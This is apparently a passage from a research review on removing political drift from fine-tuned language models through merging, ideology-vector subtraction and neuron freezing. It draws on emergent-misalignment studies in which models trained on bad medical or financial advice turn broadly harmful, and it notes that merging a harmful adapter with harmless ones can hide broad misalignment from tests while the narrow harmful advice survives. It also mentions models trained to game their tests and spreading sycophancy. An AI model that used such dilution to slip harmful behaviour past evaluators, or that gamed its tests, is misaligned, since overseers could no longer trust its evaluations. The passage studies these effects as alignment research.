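The pretrained model also has a political lean of its own. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 89 political statements, using 30 combinations of wording and prompt, and scored the answers from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Pretrained models scored around zero, and their instruction-trained versions were further left in all three open-weight families. But the pretrained scores are very uncertain. One Llama model seemed moderately left-leaning with one prompt and strongly right-leaning with another.

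The right model to merge with is the original chat model from before fine-tuning, which for a LoRA adapter is the frozen model underneath it. If fine-tuning has moved the chat model to the right, merging it with the pretrained model instead could push it further right. If the model has drifted left, the same merge might bring its average score back to where it started, which would look like a successful repair. But it would do so partly by undoing instruction training, and individual answers might still differ from the original's.

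### How fast broad misalignment fades

*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* by Zhou and Rodolà (2026) provides the closest evidence on whether drift fades before the target stance. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to give one kind of bad advice also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The bad advice is analogous to the target stance, and the harmful answers to unrelated questions are analogous to off-target drift.

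Zhou and Rodolà used four LoRA adapters that other researchers had released for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each adapter had been trained on either bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Zhou and Rodolà asked each model eight general questions and eight matching questions from the adapter's field. For example, a general question about feeling bored became one about feeling bored in a hospital or a bank. Another language model judged which coherent answers were misaligned. Without adapters, the models gave no misaligned answers to either set.

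They then diluted each adapter with a harmless one trained on an unrelated task:

ΔW(λ) = (1 − λ)ΔW_adapter + λΔW_other

They rescaled the harmless adapter to match the size of the first adapter in each part of the model, so that λ meant the same thing whichever adapter they used. Seven values of λ from 0.1 to 0.6 and four adapters gave 28 comparisons.

Broad misalignment had faded significantly more than the narrow behaviour in 22 of the 28 comparisons, and significantly less in none. For the Qwen medical adapter, the gap was 8 percentage points at λ = 0.1 and 27 points at λ = 0.4, where 10% of the broad misalignment and 37% of the bad medical advice remained. Most of the six inconclusive comparisons were at the lowest value of λ, where little had changed, or at high values, where both behaviours had nearly vanished.

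In the terms used for political repairs, λ = 0.4 gives a residual drift of 0.10 but a retention of only 0.37, so most of the stance is gone. Both behaviours fell faster than the weights did, since proportional fading would have left 60% of each. Keeping most of the stance would require a much smaller λ. In a smaller set of runs, λ = 0.2 kept about 70% of the bad medical advice in both models and left 55% of the broad misalignment in Qwen and 44% in Llama. This is better than both behaviours fading at the same rate, but the repair is only partial.

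Zhou and Rodolà repeated the test on the Llama adapters with a mathematics adapter and a retrieval adapter as diluters, and the ordering never reversed. Changing the judge's thresholds did not reverse it either. Diluting the Qwen medical adapter with a random one left 38% of the broad misalignment and 67% of the narrow behaviour.

They attribute the gap to redundancy. When they deleted random entries from an adapter's weight change, with no second adapter involved, the narrow behaviour survived better than the broad misalignment in all 30 cases. With 60% of the entries left, the Qwen adapters kept about 30% of the narrow behaviour, but no adapter kept more than about 10% of the broad misalignment. Training seems to store the behaviour it directly rewards in several overlapping ways, and the side effect in fewer. A political stance might survive deletion as the narrow behaviour did, since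 the training data targets it directly.

Zhou and Rodolà present this ordering as a danger because someone who merges a suspicious adapter with harmless ones and then tests for broad misalignment may find none, even though the narrow harmful advice survives. A developer removing political drift, however, wants the broad change to disappear before the narrow one.

The comparison has important limits because these experiments mixed one adapter with another, which adds a new weight change as well as weakening the old one, while merging with the original only weakens the old one. Zhou and Rodolà also ran a control that only scaled the adapter down, which for LoRA is exactly a merge with the original, and they report that it gave results in the same direction. However, they give no retention figures for this control, and they did not average all the weights of fully fine-tuned models.

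Harmful advice also differs from political opinion in that both chat models had already been trained not to give it, and the effect of that training may return as the adapter weakens. An original model with no settled view on income tax would do less to counteract the view learned in fine-tuning.

### Merging two fine-tuned models

The choice of partner mattered far more than the mixing weight. Zhou and Rodolà merged the medical adapter with the financial one, which shared its broad misalignment but not its narrow subject. At every mixing weight, between 83% and 96% of the misalignment remained, where 100% is the average of the two adapters' levels, weighted by their shares of the mix. In an equal merge, 95% remained in Qwen and 92% in Llama. With a harmless partner, 1% or less remained.

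The political equivalent would be merging a model trained to oppose gun limits with one trained to oppose higher taxes, which a developer might do to get both stances in one model. The merge would weaken each stance because only one of the models was trained on it, but the general right-leaning slant would probably survive because both models have it. In the two-part example, an equal merge with a similarly slanted tax model would keep 70% of the gun stance and all of the drift on other issues.

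Merging with a partner that lacks the slant could dilute it, but a strong partner can dilute the intended stance too. When Zhou and Rodolà skipped the rescaling and merged with the retrieval adapter at its natural size, a share of 10% removed both the narrow and the broad misalignment. A partner with the opposite slant might cancel the drift more efficiently, which would amount to subtracting a rough ideology vector, but it would also add its own stance on the issue it was trained on.

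Merging can also fail to reproduce an ability that appears only when a model trains on two tasks at once. Zhou and Rodolà tested this with activation oracles, adapters that answer questions about another model's internal activations. One adapter had learned to classify activations, another to answer questions about hidden instructions, and a third to do both. The jointly trained adapter succeeded 23.7% of the time at extracting a secret word that another model was concealing, although it had not been trained to do so. The single-task adapters reached at most 9.5%, and merges of the two reached at most 12.6%.

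The reason was that the best combination of the two single-task weight changes could reproduce only 37% of the joint weight change, measured by squared length. The missing part had no effect on its own, but adding it back restored the ability gradually, almost in proportion to the amount added.

If political drift works this way, training on guns and taxes together might give a model a conservative persona that neither dataset would produce alone. An ideology vector averaged from single-issue runs could then miss much of the drift. Training on each issue separately and merging the results might avoid creating the persona but produce weaker stances.

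### What SLERP, TIES and DARE change

*Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following (2026)* explains that SLERP follows an arc instead of a straight line to preserve the overall size of the weights when the two models are not well aligned. A fine-tuned model and its original are normally well aligned. If τ is 1% as long as θ₀ and perpendicular to it, the weight vector halfway along the straight line is only about 0.001% shorter than the one halfway along the arc, so the two methods should give nearly the same model.

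SLERP and plain averaging also give similar results when the weight changes are larger. When Hu and colleagues merged Gemma-3-12B equally with its pretrained version, SLERP scored 44.1% on MMLU-Pro and 47.5% on instruction following, while plain averaging scored 44.0% and 46.4%. The larger differences in the social-bias experiments came from merging with a deliberately inverted model.

DARE deletes a random fraction of the weight changes and scales up the rest to compensate. For example, if it deletes half, it doubles the others. When the fine-tuned model is merged with the original, this gives the same result on average as plain averaging, with some added noise. TIES only drops small changes in this merge, because the original's weight change is zero and there are no sign conflicts to resolve.

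Dropping small weight changes does little to separate the narrow behaviour from the broad misalignment. When Zhou and Rodolà kept only the largest quarter of the entries in the Qwen adapter, 86% of the narrow behaviour and 74% of the broad misalignment remained. Plain dilution at λ = 0.1 gave about the same result.

When the merge partner was another adapter, TIES at λ = 0.1 on Qwen left 48% of the broad misalignment and 66% of the narrow behaviour, while plain averaging left 85% of each. Because TIES reduced both more, it is fairer to compare the methods at settings where each keeps about half of the narrow behaviour.

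| Method (Qwen) | λ | Narrow behaviour kept | Broad misalignment remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.3 | 50% | 34% |
| DARE | 0.3 | 55% | 30% |
| TIES | 0.2 | 50% | 26% |
| DARE and TIES together | 0.25 | 48% | 25% |

On Llama, the last two methods did not show the same small advantage. Plain averaging kept 53% of the narrow behaviour with 25% of the broad misalignment remaining, while DARE and TIES together kept 49% with 33% remaining. Each figure is based on about 480 answers, so differences this small could be noise.

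Farn and colleagues saw a bigger difference after medical training, with harmful compliance of 0.3% for plain averaging and nearly 6% for SLERP and DARE. However, they chose how much of each model to use separately for each method, which may explain the gap. Plain averaging is the sensible default for a political merge because it has only one setting to tune.

### Whether traits fade separately

Merging repairs the model only if the target stance and the drift respond differently to λ. In *Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024) measured such responses for five features of style: simplicity, formality, politeness, sentiment and humour. For each feature, they trained two LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B, one at each extreme, and gradually interpolated between them.

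Politeness, formality and simplicity changed roughly in proportion to the blending weights. Sentiment and humour levelled off near the extremes, an effect that can keep a strongly trained stance in place. The blended models behaved much like models trained on the two datasets mixed in the same proportions, with an average difference of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an equal blend of left-trained and right-trained copies might resemble a copy trained on half of each dataset.

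When Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis averaged the weights of models fine-tuned for different features, adjusting one feature usually had little effect on the others, probably because the weight changes were nearly perpendicular. However, humour, formality and simplicity sometimes interfered with one another when the interfering feature's share of the mixture passed about 0.4 to 0.6.

Political issues are likely to be more entangled than most features of style. The style adapters were trained on very different texts, such as children's stories and film reviews, but datasets on guns and taxes would share a format and often a line of argument. Sun and colleagues found that personality vectors trained on similar dialogues overlapped, and that merging several worked less well than merging one, although DARE helped somewhat.

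Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis also pushed the weights beyond the two extremes. The features kept changing smoothly for about one more full step in either direction, then the text deteriorated. A repair that removes part of the weight change and scales up the rest to restore the stance could run into the same problem. When Hu and colleagues multiplied Gemma's whole instruction-training change by 1.6, its score on hard mathematics problems fell from 55.8% to 21.4%. A political fine-tune changes the weights far less, so it should tolerate more scaling.

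## Whether a stance and the wider ideology can be separated in the weights

Subtraction and projection can repair a politically fine-tuned model only if four premises hold:

- Training on different political issues changes the weights in a partly common, partisan way.
- An engineer can estimate this common component without using content about the target issue.
- The component's effects on the answers roughly add to those of the rest of the weight change, at the strengths a repair needs.
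- The target stance survives without the component.

Merging with the original needs no estimate, but it still relies on the stance outlasting the drift as the weight change shrinks.

### What weight disentanglement requires

In a model with complete weight disentanglement, training on guns would leave every other answer alone and there would be nothing to repair. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, introduced the term with a formal definition. Let f(x; θ) be the output of a model with weights θ on input x, and suppose there are T tasks whose inputs don't overlap, with task vectors τ₁ to τ_T. The model is disentangled if, for any strengths α₁ to α_T within some range,

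f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) when x belongs to task t

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ₀) when x belongs to none of the tasks

So an input responds to its own task's vector and ignores the rest. The response doesn't have to be proportional to the strength.

With a single task vector for guns, the second line becomes f(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) for every question that isn't about guns. Off-target drift violates this equation, so any model that needs a political repair is not disentangled. The repair therefore depends on splitting the task vector itself into a part that affects answers about guns and a part that affects all other answers. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that such a split exists.

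A linear approximation shows what the split would have to achieve. For a small weight change, the output on x shifts by about τ · J(x), where J(x) lists how quickly the output changes as each weight changes. After subtraction, the remaining shift is (τ − βv) · J(x). A perfect repair needs

βv · J(x) = τ · J(x) for every question on the other issues

v · J(x) = 0 for every question on the target issue

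An ideology vector made from training on other issues usually fails the second condition, because that training tends to shift the model's answers about guns too.

Liu, Yin and colleagues proved in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) that two tasks are disentangled under this approximation if they use separate internal features, which they define as columns of the weight matrices. They say tasks rarely do this, and the proof doesn't cover tasks that share a feature. They also reduced interference between tasks in CLIP image models by adding a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each weight change to be perpendicular to each other, but this can't help a model that has already been fine-tuned.

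Disentanglement also depends on what the model learned before fine-tuning. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found disentanglement in pre-trained CLIP models but not in models with random weights. A language model learns from text by people whose views on one political issue tend to predict their views on others, so pre-training may have linked these issues in the model.

### A component shared across issues

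Zhang and colleagues looked for shared political features inside Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and two Qwen2.5 models, using the six topics in the IdeoINST dataset: crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science. For each topic, they trained one left-leaning and one right-leaning copy of a model, ran both over the same text, and measured how differently each neuron (a single unit in a feed-forward block) responded. They then listed the 5% of neurons that differed most.

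Neurons on all six lists, called general political neurons, made up about 4.35% of the total. The other neurons on each topic's list, about 0.65% of the total, were its topic-specific neurons. These figures add up to 5% only because that was the cut-off, so they don't measure how much of a model is political. The overlap is more informative, since about 87% of the neurons on each list appeared on all six, and random lists would have had almost none in common.

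Some of that overlap may have little to do with politics, because certain neurons probably vary a lot between any two fine-tuned copies. Running the same comparison on non-political copies would show how many do. The score also squares the differences, so it counts a neuron as shared even if two topics push it in opposite directions.

Zhang and colleagues got better evidence from a patching test. They recorded the activations of the chosen neurons in a right-trained model and copied only those into the original model as it generated answers. Copying the general neurons' activations moved Llama-3.1-8B to the right on all six topics. Copying those of one topic's specific neurons clearly moved its answers on that topic and had only a small effect on the others. The other three models behaved similarly, so political stance seems to have both a shared part and an issue-specific part, at least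 in the activations.

The results from GPT-4.1 also suggest a common component. Graham and colleagues found that training on a progressive listener's opinions about music moved the model's score on the OpinionsQA survey questions to +0.076, close to the +0.072 after left-leaning economics training. Both datasets substantially shifted the model's answers on many of the same topics, including gun policy, family and relationships, and economic inequality. Neither dataset was about guns, and the two had little in common apart from their political associations.

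The common component need not be a single left-right scale. Hu and colleagues give the example of France's National Front, which people usually describe as far right although it supports left-leaning economic policies. A component estimated from American issues might push such a party's economic positions in the wrong direction.

### Estimating the component from other issues

Leaving out the target issue, such as guns, would hardly change which neurons count as general. All six topic lists share 4.35% of neurons, so any five share at least that many, and they can't share more than 5%. But the shared neurons only show where the changes occur, and an ideology vector also needs their direction and size.

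Removing a direction estimated from other data can increase misalignment, as Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They trained Olmo-3.1-32B on bad medical advice, after which 4.48% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Removing a misalignment direction found in that model's own activations lowered the figure to 1.30%, but removing one found in a copy trained to write insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

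The format of the training data seems to explain much of the mismatch. The directions from medical and financial advice, both written as answers to people's questions, had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while the medical and insecure-code directions had a similarity of −0.04. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as code for a Qwen model, keeping its content, the new direction had a similarity of only 0.46 to the old one.

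This is fairly encouraging for a political repair if the engineer can write the other issues' training examples in the same format as the gun examples. It is also a strong reason not to borrow an ideology vector from a model trained on text in a different format, such as using one trained on partisan tweets to repair one trained on long policy answers. These edits were made to activations, so the size of the effect may differ for weights.

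*An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a study of the same kind of misalignment, first found that a few well-behaved examples seemed to reverse it almost at once, but then traced most of this effect to differences in response length. Once the lengths matched, models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. This is another reason to match the lengths of the left- and right-leaning answers.

### Whether the effects add at the strengths used

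If effects add, subtracting v moves the fine-tuned model's answers by about as much as it moves the original's. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested a similar condition in CLIP. They added two task vectors to the model at once and counted how often its predictions differed from those it made with only the vector for the task being tested. Differences were rare when both vectors were added at low strength and more common when both strengths exceeded 1. The best strength for combining tasks was usually below 1.

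By this standard, subtracting v at a strength of 1 or less is reasonable if v is about as long as an ordinary task vector. A noisy v that has to be subtracted at a strength of 3 or 4 is much riskier.

The effects of weight changes can add together even if the model isn't linear in its weights, and CLIP wasn't. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues replaced fine-tuned models with their linear approximations, accuracy on the models' own tasks dropped. However, the approximations were easier to edit. In the largest model, subtracting a task vector lowered average accuracy on the unwanted tasks to 12.1% for the approximation and 18.0% for the ordinary version, while accuracy on ImageNet was nearly the same for both. Training the model in linear form from the start lowered accuracy on the unwanted tasks to 7.9%. Some side effects of subtraction therefore come from the model's non-linear behaviour,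 and choosing a better v wouldn't remove them.

The personality adapters for Llama-3.1-8B are the best sign that effects can add in a chat model, because combining two traits moved each about as far as its own adapter did alone. Removal may be less reliable than addition. Tam suggests that after a partisan direction is removed from one layer of Llama, later layers may rebuild it from redundant copies elsewhere in the activations. That could explain why pushing along the direction reliably changed the model's text, while removing it left some answers with a partisan lean.

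### Freezing the general neurons

The hardest premise to support is that the target stance survives without the common component. The most direct political evidence comes from InhibitFT, a training method that Zhang and colleagues built on their neuron lists. It fine-tunes a model on one topic's right-leaning answers while freezing the output weights and biases of the general political neurons.

They measured drift as the root mean square of the shifts on the other five topics, using scores from −1 for left to 1 for right. The table gives the average drift across the six possible training topics and includes a control in which they froze randomly chosen neurons.

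| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random neurons frozen | General neurons frozen | Reduction from ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 35% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction in drift of 20%. In three of the four models, this figure matches the absolute fall in the drift score, about 0.2 points. The reduction is between 33% and 40% of the drift that ordinary fine-tuning caused. Freezing random neurons did not help, so the choice of neurons mattered.

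The models still moved on the trained topic about as far as under ordinary fine-tuning. This is evidence that a model can hold a stance with less of the wider ideology. But 60% to 67% of the drift remained, and the reduction varied widely. In Llama-3.1-8B, drift fell by about half after training on crime and guns, but by only 8% after training on science.

One possible reason is that InhibitFT leaves most of the network, including the attention layers, free to learn the general lean. When Zhang and colleagues froze more neurons by raising the cut-off for the neuron lists from 5% to 25%, average drift in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.42 to 0.58. They attribute the increase to a less precise separation between general and topic-specific neurons. But every neuron frozen at the lower cut-off was also frozen at the higher one, so the extra drift must have come from changes to other weights. If training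 can produce the general lean in other weights, the lean is unlikely to be confined to one small set of neurons.

Some of the remaining drift may also come directly from the training data. Zhang and colleagues' sample question for crime and guns is whether the criminal justice system treats black people less fairly than white people. A model trained on answers to questions like that learns a position on race as well as crime, so no method should be expected to undo the shift on race while keeping the whole trained stance.

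InhibitFT also has an advantage over any repair made after training. While the general neurons are frozen, training can adjust the other weights until the model gives the target answers. Subtraction removes the common component from a finished model, with no further training to compensate for the loss. The stance could therefore survive InhibitFT intact but lose much of its strength under subtraction.

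### Why training may favour the broad change

Soligo, Turner and colleagues give a reason to expect that a stance will be hard to separate from the wider ideology. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), they argue that a model trained on one kind of harmful advice becomes harmful in general because that is the easier solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues note in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that this conclusion rests on measures of efficiency and stability.

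A language model can already write in a conservative voice because its training data includes a lot of conservative writing. Fine-tuning it on conservative answers about guns could make that voice the default. To change only its position on guns, the model would also have to learn not to use the voice on other topics, and examples that are all about guns don't teach it that.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No run behaved much better on general questions at a similar or lower training loss. Across most of their models and datasets, broad misalignment grew as the models fitted the narrow data more closely.

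Changing which layers can learn has worked better. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic advice in one field and measured the same behaviour in others. When all the layers could change, the two rates followed a regular pattern:

Φ⁻¹(rate in another field) ≈ a + b Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained field)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into standard deviations, so 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope b measures how strongly the behaviour spreads. Changing the LoRA rank or weight decay altered the slope by at most 0.13 in Qwen2.5-14B. These changes mostly made the model learn both behaviours more, or both less.

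The slope for unsafe medical advice spreading to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. If training raised the unsafe rate on medical questions from 50% to 84%, the rate on do-it-yourself questions would rise from 16% to about 36% when training the first three layers, and to about 26% when training the last three. So a model can learn the narrow behaviour well with less spillover, although some remains.

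Sycophancy spread almost completely, whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. Political drift may or may not spread the same way. One reason for caution is that most of the general political neurons were in the top layers, where late-layer training would still change them.

How far a trained habit spreads also depends on the context of training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes training a model to game its tests while an opening instruction gave it a role, such as a competitor or a playful mentor. The habit stayed largely within that role. It spread far more widely if the model had first learned to write in the role much as it normally would. A measure of how confined the habit was to the role fell from 34.6 points to 2.0 for the competitor and from 18.5 to −0.1 for the mentor. This fits the idea that training changes a persona, and that changes to a persona close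 to the model's usual one affect most of its answers.

Li and colleagues dispute the persona explanation. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, they found that harmful behaviour weakened as questions became less similar to the training data, with similarity measured from the original model's activations (average rank correlation −0.73). Models that they prompted, rather than fine-tuned, to be evil showed no consistent pattern, so fine-tuning doesn't seem to switch on one persona everywhere. For politics, their account predicts more drift on issues that the model represents as similar to guns. This fits the uneven drift in Llama-2-7B, but less easily explains why opinions about music shift answers about guns.

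If fine-tuning installs one conservative persona, a single ideology vector could capture most of the drift, but the gun stance may also depend on that persona, so subtracting the vector could weaken the stance too. If the change instead spreads from guns to similar issues, more of the stance may be specific to guns, but the drift will vary by issue and one vector will fit it poorly.

Good evidence that narrow solutions exist doesn't show that a particular fine-tuned model contains one. In the earlier two-part example, the first number is the partisan part of the weight change and the second is the gun-specific part. Changes of (0, 5), (2, 3) and (5, 0) all move the gun stance by 5, so gun questions alone can't distinguish them. Removing the partisan part leaves all of the stance in the first case, 60% in the second and none in the third. Subtracting the ideology vector can't turn (5, 0) into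 (0, 5) at any strength, because it never adds to the gun-specific part.

The amount of drift suggests which case applies, since (5, 0) would move other issues as far as guns, and GPT-4.1 came close to that after economics training. For such a model, an edit that doesn't act on gun prompts is more likely to work than plain subtraction. It would still have to distinguish gun questions from tax questions by their inputs, and the heavy overlap among political neurons suggests this will be difficult.

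## How to test a repair, and what it must beat

As of December 2026, nobody has published an experiment that subtracts an ideology vector from a politically fine-tuned language model, projects one out, or merges such a model with its original. Researchers have tested parts of this separately. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) describes LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT, two models fine-tuned to lean left and right, but the OpenAI service used to train them keeps their weights private. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* describes shifting the political answers of open models by editing their activations. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes making a vector from two small fine-tunes with opposite aims, as one could with a left-leaning and a right-leaning fine-tune. Removing such a vector reduced sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what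 they want to hear. The weight edits often carried over to new situations better than activation edits did.

Agarwal and Choudhury came closest when they reversed a model's preference between two moral values. But they tested each reversed model only on dilemmas about the same two values, so the effect on its other preferences is unknown. They also tried to combine a vector for honesty over justice with one for justice over autonomy, hoping to get honesty over autonomy. The combination performed close to chance, and the vectors were more than 80 degrees apart. If political stances were that separate in the weights, an ideology vector averaged over several issues would capture little that those issues share.

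### The models and the vector

A direct test would take fairly little computing time. It needs an open-weight model, such as Gemma-3 12B, and eight political issues that don't logically imply one another. For each issue, the tester writes right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same questions, matched in length and tone. They fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each set of answers, using a LoRA adapter, and repeat this with five random seeds, which change the order of the examples and the adapter's starting values. That makes 8 × 3 × 5 = 120 adapters. Graham and colleagues trained 16 adapters for Gemma in about 1.3 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, so 120 would take around ten hours.

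Each issue takes a turn as the target. When the target is gun ownership, the tester trains the ideology vector on answers about four of the other issues and uses questions on those four to choose the strength. The tester then measures the final residual drift only on the remaining three issues, because a vector trained partly on tax answers could undo a shift on taxes without removing any general lean.

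Testing a repair on both left-trained and right-trained versions of a model shows whether the repair only makes the model evasive. Zhang and colleagues found that all four of their models leaned left before political training. If a repair pushed every answer to the middle, a right-trained version of such a model would move back towards its original position and seem partly repaired, but a left-trained version would end up to the right of its original position.

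The tester should fix the rule for choosing the repair's strength before seeing any results. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) does this for robots that must lose one skill and keep others. It selects the smallest strength at which the robot never completes the unwanted task, then the best performance on the control tasks. For a political repair, the rule could be to use the smallest strength that halves the drift on the four tuning issues. Without a fixed rule and separate test issues, the best of many settings will look better than it is. Agarwal and Choudhury tried 77 combinations of two strengths in their first coarse search alone, and they rightly reported the best combination's score on fresh dilemmas.

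### Two control vectors

One control is to subtract a random vector that has the same length as v in every weight matrix and, for LoRA adapters, the same rank. If this reduces drift as much as subtracting v does, the political content of v contributed nothing to the reduction.

Beating a random vector is a weak test, though. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) compared different changes to Qwen2.5-14B's weights with the direction that most effectively pushes the model towards misaligned answers. The cosine with that direction was 0.019 for the first training step on insecure code, 0.023 for the first step on ordinary, harmless chat, and about 0.000003 for a random direction. So almost any vector learned from real text may affect a model's answers far more than a random one of the same size.

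The test therefore needs a second control vector that comes from real training. The tester could train pairs of copies of the model, one on formal and one on casual answers to non-political questions, and build a contrast vector from them the same way as v. If subtracting that vector also removed much of the drift, the repair would be working through tone or general damage to the fine-tuning.

### Forced choices and free text

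Forced-choice and open questions can give very different results for the same model. When Graham and colleagues trained Gemma on the country fan's opinions about music, the judge's average score for its open answers moved right by only 0.038, but the model's share of left-coded choices on the forced-choice test fell from 39% to 12%. A model can hedge in an open answer, but it can't when it must choose A or B, and a slight change in preference can flip a close choice.

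Training can also keep a political lean out of a model's text without removing it from the model. Tam pushed the activations of two versions of Llama 3.1 8B along a direction linked to anti-Biden rhetoric. On a prompt about diversity policies, the base version wrote a dismissive response and the instruction-trained version stayed balanced, although the partisan score moved by the same amount in both. A repair tested only on open-ended answers could therefore look complete while much of the drift remained.

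The forced-choice test needs a check for models that ignore the question, because they land near the centre of the political map and can be mistaken for moderate ones. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) describes a balanced set of statements on which a model that answers at random, or always gives the same response, agrees with any assigned political position exactly half the time. Comparing a repaired model near the centre with this baseline can show whether it is moderate or broken.

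Recording the probabilities of both options in a forced choice gives the tester more information than recording only the winner. Nadaf's misalignment tests suggest that this extra information is useful. On a measure based on the probabilities of fixed answers, the first training step on insecure code pushed Qwen2.5-14B slightly further towards misaligned answers than the first step on the same code presented as teaching material. After 375 steps, a judge reading the trained models' own answers did not rate the insecure-code models as more misaligned than the teaching-material models.

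A repair could bring the average score back to normal and still leave some extreme answers in place, so the tester should count those separately, using a judge model that played no part in the training. The right-trained GPT-4.1, for example, gave extreme answers to 70% of the open-ended requests for its view of Jewish people and to none of those about gay marriage.

General ability needs testing too, preferably with tasks the original model gets right about half the time. GPT-4.1 scores 94.6% on the GSM8K mathematics problems, so moderate damage to harder reasoning might not lower its score. The repaired model should still be able to summarise what each party believes and argue either side on request.

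### Why small drift needs so many questions

Right-leaning economics training moved Gemma's average score by −0.039 over 400 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.056 to −0.021. That interval implies that the shifts on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 0.18. Suppose a repair halves the drift, a change of about 0.02, and that its effect varies between questions by the same amount. An 80% chance of detecting it then takes about

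n = (2.8 × 0.18 / 0.02)² ≈ 635 questions

where 2.8 is the usual multiplier for this chance of detection at the 5% significance level. Telling a repair that leaves half the drift from one that leaves a quarter means detecting a change of 0.01, which takes about 2,500 questions. After left-leaning training, where the drift was +0.087, about 110 questions would be enough to detect a halving.

Adding new questions makes an estimate more reliable than repeating the same ones. For example, 28% of the right-trained GPT-4.1's open answers were extreme, but that figure is based on 160 answers to only eight questions, and its confidence interval runs from 7% to 48%.

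Small samples also inflate measured residual drift, because noise counts as drift. With 40 questions per issue and the same spread, the standard error for each issue would be about 0.028. Around half of a 0.04 drift could then appear to remain even after a perfect repair. The tester can estimate this false drift by running the original model twice and comparing the two sets of scores.

Measuring retention has a similar problem. Graham and colleagues used 25 economics questions to measure the trained change, and their interval for the right-trained GPT-4.1 was −0.31 to −0.15. Reducing the margin of error to a tenth of the shift would take about 300 questions on the target issue.

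More questions can't make up for too few training runs. If s is the standard deviation between seeds, q the standard deviation between questions, S the number of seeds and n the number of questions, the standard error is roughly

√(s²/S + q²/n)

Suppose, for illustration, that the drift varies between seeds by 0.015. The error from a single run is then at least 0.015, however many questions the tester asks. Averaging five runs reduces the part due to seeds to about 0.007. The Gemma intervals come from one seed, so they don't include this source of error.

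In related experiments, results can vary widely between seeds. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each. Three became significantly misaligned with one seed but not the other.

The wording of the questions also adds noise. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* uses 11 paraphrases of each statement, and *Navigating the digital spectrum* covers 300 prompt configurations. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports no significant effect of dataset type in about 3,000 runs of the test on models fine-tuned with eight datasets. This may be because the datasets carried little political information, but a short questionnaire could also miss a drift as small as Gemma's.

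### Comparing whole curves

The tester should apply each repair at a range of strengths, from zero to somewhat beyond full strength, and plot residual drift against retention. If a repair only weakens the fine-tuning, its curve follows the diagonal from (1, 1) to (0, 0). A useful repair's curve falls below that diagonal because it leaves less drift at the same retention.

Comparing repairs at a single strength each can be misleading. Suppose one repair has a retention of 0.9 and a residual drift of 0.5, while another has a retention of 0.6 and a residual drift of 0.2. The second removes more drift but keeps less of the stance, and the first might do better than the second at a higher strength. Comparing the two curves at a retention of 0.9 shows which repair leaves less drift at the point most developers would care about.

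The same plot should include merging with the original model, because merging needs no ideology vector. If subtraction doesn't beat merging by more than the margin of error, the extra training runs used to make the vector gave no benefit. Subtraction's advantage should appear on the three untouched issues, after both left and right training, and on both kinds of question.

### Cheaper and earlier remedies

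A developer who hasn't yet trained the model, or who still has the data, can try to prevent the drift instead. The tester should plot curves for prevention methods too, by varying the share of generic data, the stopping point or the learning rate.

The simplest alternative is to put a few examples in the prompt instead of changing the weights. In Graham and colleagues' prompting test, right-leaning economics examples gave GPT-4.1 about 90% of the shift on economics that fine-tuning produced, with about 20% of the drift, which is hard for any weight repair to match. Left-leaning examples did much worse, with about 80% of the shift and 75% of the drift. Telling GPT-4.1 to confine the perspective to economics might reduce the drift further. But users may be able to override a prompt, and a prompt doesn't help anyone who needs the stance built into the weights.

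Mixing ordinary assistant data into the training takes little extra work. Graham and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on the 200 economics answers together with 200 answers about programming, productivity and everyday tasks. With left-leaning economics answers, the average drift shrank from +0.20 to +0.10 and remained significant in all ten areas. With right-leaning ones, it shrank to −0.02 and remained significant only for the environment and for science and technology. The researchers suggest that the results differ because the original model leans left, so right-leaning training has to work against that lean.

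However, they don't report how far the mixed models moved on economics. GPT-4.1 was trained on each economics answer as many times as before, so it may have learned the stance just as well. But if the generic data weakened the stance as much as it reduced the drift, mixing would be no better than a weaker fine-tune. They could measure this with just the 25 economics questions they already had.

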